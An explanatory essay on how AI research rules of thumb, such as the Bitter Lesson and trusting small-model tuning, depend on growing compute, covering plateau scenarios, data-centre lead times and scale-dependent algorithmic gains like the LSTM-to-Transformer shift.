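# AI research rules of thumb learned while compute was growing, and how they could mislead AI researchers if growth stops

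## The rules of thumb, the AI researchers and what a compute plateau would be

In machine learning, people build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, a computer runs it on some data, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the loss, makes those changes and repeats the process. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task is to predict each next token. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

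Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a bigger model or more training text means more compute. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI (2025) estimate in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running for two months at 30% of their top speed, perform about 10^24 FLOP. A frontier run, which is a leading developer's largest training run at a given time, takes far more.

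Hyperparameters are settings that researchers must choose before training because training doesn't adjust them. For instance, the learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the model's weights is, and the batch size sets how much text the model processes between adjustments. A bad learning rate can ruin a run. Trying twenty learning rates on a frontier run would be too expensive, so researchers test them on small models and use the results to choose the rate for the large one.

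### Four rules

The compute in frontier runs has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and researchers learned what works while that was happening. Four of their rules of thumb matter here:

- Prefer simple methods that can use more compute, as Richard Sutton urged in a well-known 2019 essay.
- Discount clever tricks that bring small gains.
- Judge an idea by how its gain changes with scale, since some gains grow as compute rises and others shrink.
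- Trust settings tuned on small models.

Each of these rules of thumb relies on a guess that a larger training run will follow. Suppose a researcher turns down a trick that would save 10% of the compute, because next year's run will be four times as large and the trick would complicate the code. That is sensible if the larger run happens, but if next year's run is the same size as this year's, the 10% saving may be the best improvement available.

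Human researchers would presumably notice that growth had stopped and change their habits, if slowly. But AI researchers, meaning AI systems that propose, choose, run or judge machine learning experiments, have habits too, and they already do a good deal of the work. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

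METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how AI assistance had affected Anthropic's pace and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one treats the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Readers also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

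### Three kinds of plateau

A compute plateau is a period in which the compute available for AI stops growing or grows far more slowly than before. No plateau is under way. If one came, it could take at least three forms, which would affect researchers in quite different ways.

In a frontier-run plateau, the largest run stops growing while the rest of a laboratory's compute keeps growing. This could happen if a developer decided that bigger runs were no longer worthwhile. A run of the same size would then take up a shrinking share of the laboratory's compute. If a frontier run uses a tenth of a laboratory's research compute and the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the same run will use about a sixtieth two years later. Researchers could then test an idea at full size several times, and would have much less need to guess from small models.

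In a total plateau, all compute stops growing, including the compute for experiments. Full-size tests take as much compute as before, so researchers still have to extrapolate from small models, but they can no longer expect a larger run next year. A small saving in compute stays useful for longer because no big increase in hardware makes it negligible, but the compute for finding such savings is also fixed.

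In a price-rate plateau, budgets stop growing and compute rises only as fast as chips become cheaper. In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. Dividing the first growth rate by the second suggests that performance per dollar grew roughly 1.3 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip rose faster, at 1.6 times a year, but better chips also cost more. At 1.3 times a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes eight or nine years, compared with two and a half at the supercomputers' past growth rate of about 2.5 times a year. A method that needs ten times today's compute to beat its rivals would still win eventually, but most of the researchers who bet on it would have moved to other projects by then. Growth may be even slower than 1.3 times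 a year if budgets are flat, because sales of AI chips pay for the development of the next ones.

### How fast compute is growing now

Computing capacity is still growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, during the rush for H100 chips that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin, shows up in the sales figures.

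The world's total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from the new capacity added each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in January 2026 that total capacity was doubling every seven months. This is compatible with slower growth in new capacity, because a stock built up during a surge keeps growing faster than its additions for a while. The distinction also affects what counts as a plateau. If additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year and then freeze at their current level, the stock still doubles in about 13 months and doubles again in about 26 more, leaving aside chips that wear out. Researchers would therefore see growth in total capacity slow gradually if chip production stopped growing.

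The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the global total. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. That growth came partly from a rising share of the total, and that share cannot keep rising indefinitely. The size of the largest AI data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count in June 2026.

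### Reasons growth could slow

The most detailed case for a slowdown is the lead-time argument of Edelman and Ho. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but the returns are uncertain and a mistake would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. So they increase it in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check what the last step earned before paying for the next. How fast compute grows then depends on how long each step takes, from planning a project to deploying the model. Bigger steps take longer because they require slower kinds of construction.

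| A laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

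In total, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the lengthening delays would push that back to around 2035.

The argument concerns a laboratory's total compute, which can stop growing while its largest training runs keep growing. Edelman and Ho think developers could keep frontier runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the total. That would leave less compute for experiments. If a frontier run takes a tenth of a laboratory's research compute and the total stays flat, one fivefold increase brings the run to half, and a second would need more compute than the laboratory has. During this shift, researchers would see record-breaking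 runs while the supply of experiments shrank, the reverse of a frontier-run plateau.

The argument's weak point is that lead times can shrink under pressure. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and better measures of economic value could let investors judge a model before it reaches customers. Edelman and Ho acknowledge all this, and accept that the added delay per tenfold step might be only four months, but they still expect a slowdown. The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are not strong evidence against this, because the longest delays in their table are for investments of $300 billion or more.

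Politics has also added a delay that is not in the table. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to halt new large data centres, for up to a year (Associated Press, in ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The pause covers sites that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*, 2026). On its own it has little effect on AI, because the biggest centres were not going to New York anyway. Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill, and proposals in at least a dozen states had made little progress.

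Local limits have spread further. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. On November 3, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted five full bans and twelve partial ones among the results. Ohio had 21 of the measures. With over 200 working data centres, it matters more to the industry than New York. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned any centre using more than 25 megawatts, well below the roughly 300 that Colossus needs.

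When a town votes to keep out a data centre, the developer can go to the next county. These votes will probably lengthen the search for sites and the wait for permits, which adds to the lead-time argument, but they don't cap compute by themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which shortages of energy and chips stall AI progress, and considers it unlikely because no flattening is visible yet. That is a fair description of the curve so far, but it is weak evidence about constraints that take three to five years to have an effect.

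### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how a compute slowdown would affect the time horizon of AI agents, which METR tracks. The time horizon is the length of software task that an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 50% reliability, it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

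Their model has two equations. In the first, task length $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by a factor $A$ for the quality of the algorithms:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $E$ grows steadily, that ratio settles down, and algorithms end up improving at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Writing $g$ for a growth rate gives

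$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, then $g_C$ and $g_E$ are equal, and task length grows in proportion to compute. Halve the growth of compute and the growth of task length also halves.

This works only if $\varepsilon$ stays constant. To check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within groups, and for about 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of text. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute meant tasks nearly three times as long. The trend flattened somewhat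 at the top. The comparison covers only two families, and the paper does not treat the result as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, which keep compute near its old trend until about 2028, after which growth slows. AI agents would then reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

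The equation also gives a rough ranking of the three plateaus. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.95, a value the paper takes from a separate estimate for OpenAI, a frontier-run plateau removes about half of the growth in task length, as long as experimental compute keeps growing as before. A price-rate plateau removes about three quarters. In a total plateau, the growth rate falls gradually towards zero. With $E$ fixed, $A^{\beta}$ still rises by the same amount each year, so algorithms keep improving, but by ever smaller percentages. These results are calculated from a model and are not based on measurements of a plateau.

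The model's most questionable assumption is that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Because of this assumption, the model cannot produce a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on fixed hardware. Adding human staff to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then reduces the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and AI researchers could increase research labour much faster. METR's finding about Anthropic supports this possibility but doesn't settle the matter, because it rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause but not faster growth in experimental compute, which is the bottleneck in the model.

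The forecast dates are also outdated. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth of task length at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, while OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold. A forecast that assumes a seven-month doubling therefore starts with too low a growth rate, and the ratio of progress to compute, which the method treats as fixed, seems to have changed. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If so, part of the recent speedup came from moving compute to a better use, which a laboratory can also do on a plateau until there is little left to move.

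## How growing compute makes a method look better

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast multiplies training compute by a single factor $A$ for the quality of the algorithms. Like most estimates of algorithmic progress, it assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. That is true of some methods, but others save a larger fraction in larger runs. Such a method can seem to keep improving years after researchers found it, even though only the runs have grown.

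The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute. If the old method needs compute $C$ to reach some level of performance and the new method needs $C/f(C)$, then $f(C)$ is the gain at $C$. A gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. The gain is scale-invariant if $f(C)$ is the same at every $C$, and scale-dependent otherwise.

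### From scaling laws to the gain

A language model's loss has a floor above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above that floor, called the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of compute over wide ranges. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's is $bC^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is compute. The scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast each loss falls, while $a$ and $b$ set how high each curve sits.

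To find the gain, give the old method $C$ and the new method $C/f(C)$, and require the two losses to be equal:

$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Rearranging gives $(C/f(C))^{\beta} = (b/a)\,C^{\alpha}$. Taking the $\beta$-th root of both sides and solving for $f(C)$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the gain does not depend on $C$. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the two methods' lines are parallel, with the new one shifted to the left. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. If $\beta$ is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute grows.

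Two lines with different slopes meet somewhere. Setting $aC^{-\alpha}$ equal to $bC^{-\beta}$ gives the crossing point:

$$C_{\times} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(\beta-\alpha)}$$

For a steeper new method, $f(C)$ is below 1 to the left of the crossing point, so the new method wastes compute there. A researcher who tested only in that range would reject the method, even with good data.

The change from LSTMs to Transformers is a worked example. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, on which most of today's language models are based, can use each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling laws to both, with a loss floor of 1.9. They found $a = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$ for the LSTM, and $b = 86.2$ and $\beta = 0.093$ for a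 modern Transformer. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives a gain of about $0.00024 \times C^{0.28}$ and a crossing point near $9 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in less than a tenth of a second.

| LSTM's compute, $C$ (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain, $f(C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{13}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{15}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{14}$ | 3.7 |
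| $10^{17}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 14 |
| $10^{19}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 49 |
| $10^{21}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 180 |
| $10^{23}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 640 |
| $10^{25}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 2,300 |

Neither method changes between rows, but each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 3.6. The LSTM experiments stopped at around $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the lower rows are extrapolations. Rounding in the published exponents could by itself shift the figures by about a third.

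In this table, $C$ is the old method's compute. We can also start from a Transformer of known size and calculate how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match it. By the same algebra, this gain grows as the Transformer's compute to the power $\beta/\alpha - 1$, or about 0.39 instead of 0.28. Gundlach and colleagues use this second measure for the totals they extrapolate to 2023.

### What the experiments found

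In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from published results that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a separate rule for the learning rate of each design. These models are tiny by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which are several generations old.

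The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 29× at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that the gain depends on scale, because it needs no extrapolation to frontier runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a frontier budget in 2023. At that size, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352× gain. A better split of compute between model size and training text gives another 3.7×, and the scale-invariant improvements together give 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. It is still 6.5 times smaller than the headline 22,000×. The gap might come from better data, better tokenizers,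 many small inventions that the study left out, or errors in the exponents.

Chinchilla scaling splits compute between parameters and training tokens better than the earlier Kaplan scaling. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into bigger models, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at similar rates, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the Kaplan split would waste by assuming the Chinchilla formula for the loss is correct, rather than by training models.

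Their formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1 near $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ and about 18 at $10^{24}$. A direct comparison of the two splits near $10^{19}$ FLOP would therefore have shown a tie, however carefully someone ran it, and the mistake came to matter only because runs grew.

The smaller improvements behaved differently. Starting from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed:

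- A newer activation function, SwiGLU (the nonlinear step inside each layer), gave 1.17×.
- Rotary encodings, a way of telling the model where each token stands in the text, gave 1.44×.
- Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it gave 1.87×.
- The AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter, gave 1.67× over plain gradient descent.
- Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

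Multiplying the gains from separate changes, as forecasts of algorithmic progress often do, can overstate the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to Transformer, and got 21.7×, but the complete modern Transformer needed only 7.9× less compute than the LSTM. For the four changes that turn an early Transformer into a modern one, the product was 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×.

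They suggest an analogy with cars to explain this. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Removing one modern component from a modern network may likewise reduce performance by more than that component contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the papers introducing an improvement report much larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. Adding up the gains reported in the original papers would therefore overstate progress for both reasons.

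They call these smaller improvements scale-invariant because early and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. The fit is good, but if the small difference between the exponents is real, it would double the combined gain over seven tenfold increases in compute. That is trivial compared with 352×, but it matters to someone deciding whether to adopt all the improvements together. The researchers also didn't fit a separate scaling law for each improvement, so one that steepens the curve could be offsetting another that flattens it.

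### How far to trust the extrapolation

A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total after several tenfold increases in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%. With the curves pinned to the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without pinning the curves, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress in all these variants, so that conclusion is better supported than any of the totals.

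Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence may itself change with scale. A line that is steeper between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP may not stay steeper up to $10^{23}$. Better settings might also steepen the LSTM's curve, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Plain gradient descent similarly looked hopeless for Transformers until researchers tried very small batches and high momentum.

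Other studies disagree about whether a new method changes the exponent. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech data. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between the designs they compared, but they measured how loss falls with more data, not more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier study that also found that the largest advances depend on compute. Its researchers classified methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent partly by looking at which models used them. A method that appears only in the largest models may need large compute to work, but it may also have come from a laboratory that trains only large models.

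There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in small experiments, and fairly good evidence that it kept growing afterwards. Any estimate of its size in a frontier run is little better than a guess.

### The choice of reference method

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts Transformer, a model with many sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. Suppose a developer keeps the same design for years and trains it with more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year. But the gain over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2×, so the rate of progress from that baseline is zero.

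Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that nobody has invented anything. The first keeps rising because it counts the effect of larger runs as an improvement in the design.

This can be written as a sum. Let $g_f$ be the growth rate of the gain over a fixed old method, $g_C$ the growth rate of the new models' compute, and $g_{\text{new}}$ the rate at which new discoveries raise the gain at constant compute. Then

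$$g_f = g_{\text{new}} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha} - 1\right) g_C$$

For the Transformer and the LSTM, the bracket is about 0.39. If compute grows fourfold a year, the second term alone makes the measured gain grow 1.7-fold a year. If compute stops growing, that term goes to zero, and progress measured against the LSTM would slow sharply even if researchers kept making discoveries as fast as before. An observer with only that measure might conclude that research had got worse.

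### Level and growth

When compute stops growing, $f(C)$ also stops growing, but it doesn't fall. If frontier runs stayed at $10^{25}$ FLOP for a decade, Transformers would still beat LSTMs by a factor of thousands. The advice to use a Transformer would still hold because it depends on the level of compute, which would remain high. The same is true of the advice on balancing model size against training text, since the Kaplan split would waste as much compute in the tenth year as in the first.

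Other advice depends on growth. Take two made-up improvements to the same model. The first has a gain of 1.5 at every scale. The second has a gain of 0.8 at today's compute, so it does harm, but its gain rises as $C^{0.28}$. If compute grows fourfold a year, the second breaks even after about seven months and overtakes the first after a little over a year and a half. A researcher who backed the second early would look wise. In a price-rate plateau, with growth of 1.3 times a year, overtaking would take eight or nine years. With flat compute it would never happen, and the researcher would have given up a 1.5-fold saving for a method that makes every run worse.

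A simple way to test most advice of this kind is to ask whether it would still be right if compute stayed at today's level. The advice to use the method that gives the lowest loss in a run of this size would still be right, but the advice to use the method with the steepest curve would be right only if the planned run lies beyond the point where the curves cross.

The compute level that matters is that of the planned run, which may be far below the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at $10^{16}$ FLOP may have been only about 20× over a decade, less than the roughly 32× from Moore's law (the doubling of transistor counts about every two years) over the same period. Small laboratories have gained much less from a decade of new algorithms than the largest developers, and advice from the frontier can mislead them even while compute is still growing.

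The historical record also doesn't separate the effect of the level of compute from the effect of its growth. Retrospective studies measure the Transformer's gain at the scale of 2023 training runs, but the researchers who chose it in 2017 were training much smaller models. Part of that gain came from hardware that arrived later, so the record makes betting on methods with steep scaling curves look better than it would have looked if compute had stayed at its 2017 level.

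### The dispute over constant compute

Whether a software-only singularity is possible depends partly on how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out such a singularity by assumption. If past progress needed growing compute, progress without it would presumably be slower.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (James Tillman, Forethought, 2026) quantifies that inference. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of the progress in the constant-compute case comes from the switch to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

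These figures come from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The latest version gives a rate of 2.1× a year for 2012 to 2023, which means a doubling about every 11 months even with growing compute. The two versions' figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods, but the newer one is a reason to treat the seven-month figure with caution.

Tillman then makes the opposite argument. If each range of compute has its own pool of useful methods, the pools that researchers explored with small runs are poor evidence about the pool at $10^{27}$ or $10^{32}$ FLOP. Progress at constant compute could be faster there than the historical record suggests. Commenters on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* were split in the same way. One took the result to mean that a software-only explosion was unlikely. Another thought it meant the opposite, because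 two changes had produced nearly all the progress and nobody could tell what a third would do. With only two changes to go on, it is hard to rule out either view, though the case for slower progress at least starts from a calculation about the past.

It is also unclear whether the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues credit these models with a constant gain of about 2×, which they took from other papers because the models are hard to test at small scale. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other 20× at $10^{20}$. But the higher estimate is for the smaller amount of compute, so the two studies can't be describing the same curve. They presumably used different designs or different dense models for comparison. If the gain does grow, mixture-of-experts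 models are a scale-dependent method like the Transformer, and constant-compute progress was slower than Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply.

Much less is known about what happens after the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost never succeeds earns few rewards, so it has little to learn from. Tillman thinks this makes reinforcement learning scale-dependent, and points to work in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

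Better data is a rival explanation for fast progress. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates overall software progress at around tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold gain, and the changes in architecture look too modest to account for it. Meanwhile, developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on carefully chosen and often machine-written text. The newsletter also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

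If data explains most of the progress, a plateau in compute would do less damage. But some of that data took compute to produce, which is easy to overlook. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. The early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. On a plateau, developers could keep distilling from existing teachers, but they wouldn't have the larger ones that growth would have brought.

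### How often developers measure

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates measured progress, but thinks the error is small in the figures that AI companies use internally. Those figures matter because forecasters estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. A software-only singularity requires a high enough $r$, so overestimating efficiency growth makes such a singularity look more likely than it is.

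His argument depends on how much compute grows between two measurements. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of a little over 3. To remove the effect of growth, the company should train the 2026 algorithms with $10^{25}$ FLOP, as in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

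The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the measurements, whereas a comparison with the LSTM includes all the growth since 2012. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would shrink the error further. Each comparison starts from the latest method, so later growth in compute can't keep increasing the credit given to an old discovery.

Gundlach and colleagues' exponents allow a rough check of Davidson's argument. Suppose one year's discoveries steepened the scaling curve as much as the change from LSTMs to Transformers did, which would be exceptional. If compute tripled that year, an annual comparison would overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.5. Four quarterly comparisons, multiplied together, would overstate it by a factor of only about 1.1. So the argument passes a fairly severe test, provided that companies measure as often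 as Davidson guesses.

The remaining error matters more the closer $r$ is to the threshold. In Davidson's annual example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, and $r$ falls in proportion. Karthik Tadepalli's model of the automation of AI research, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), puts efficiency progress very close to the threshold. A self-sustaining acceleration at fixed compute occurs in 49% of the simulations, which is close enough to even that a modest correction can change the forecast. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of it.

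Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparison at constant compute. This would require one extra training run at the previous model's size, or less if they already have scaling curves for the new algorithms. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and Tillman also note that these companies have the data that could settle the question.

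Even a perfect comparison of this kind would cover only the methods that researchers had already found, and growing compute also affects which methods they find. Tillman points out that a badly built Transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM by a wide margin in a large run today, but that in a small run the difference could be too small to distinguish from noise. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as less valuable.

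How much harder it becomes to find such methods depends on the kind of plateau. In a total plateau, researchers would not see the advantage of a method whose crossing point is above the largest run they can do. In a frontier-run plateau, they could test more ideas at full size and find methods whose advantages didn't show up in small experiments, so discoveries at that size might speed up for a while after the runs stopped growing.

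## Preferring simple methods that use more compute

The best-known case for simple methods that can use more compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a two-page essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton claims that general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. He gives four cases:

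- **Chess.** The program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on very deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, when search was combined with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.
- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a US military research agency, some entrants coded in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Neural networks later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.
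- **Computer vision.** Researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced those programs.

In each case, researchers built what they knew into their programs, and the programs improved for a while. Then the improvement stopped, and a method based on search or learning did better.

### Which steps need growth

Sutton explains this pattern by the falling price of computation. He thinks researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, but "massively more computation inevitably becomes available" in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Researchers who spend time building their own knowledge into a method therefore have less time for the approach that will win, which is using more computation. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale up.

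Sutton grants, in a parenthesis in the essay, that if computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. Researchers would be in that situation if compute stopped growing. Those who remembered the essay's slogan but not its reasoning would then keep preferring simple methods that use more compute.

Only part of the argument depends on compute growth. Built-in knowledge can help at first whether or not compute is growing. A general method overtakes it only once compute reaches the crossing point, which happens soon only if compute grows fast. Where compute has already passed that point, as in chess and vision, the general method stays ahead even if growth stops.

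Of Sutton's claims, the one about timing gets the least support from his examples. Under Moore's law, compute grows threefold over a three-year project, which is hardly massive, and about a thousandfold over the two decades between the chess and Go results. Speech recognition also changed gradually, over decades. The history therefore supports a lesson about what works over a career more than one about what works in the next project. Faster growth shortened the wait, since compute that grows fivefold a year grows 125-fold in three years.

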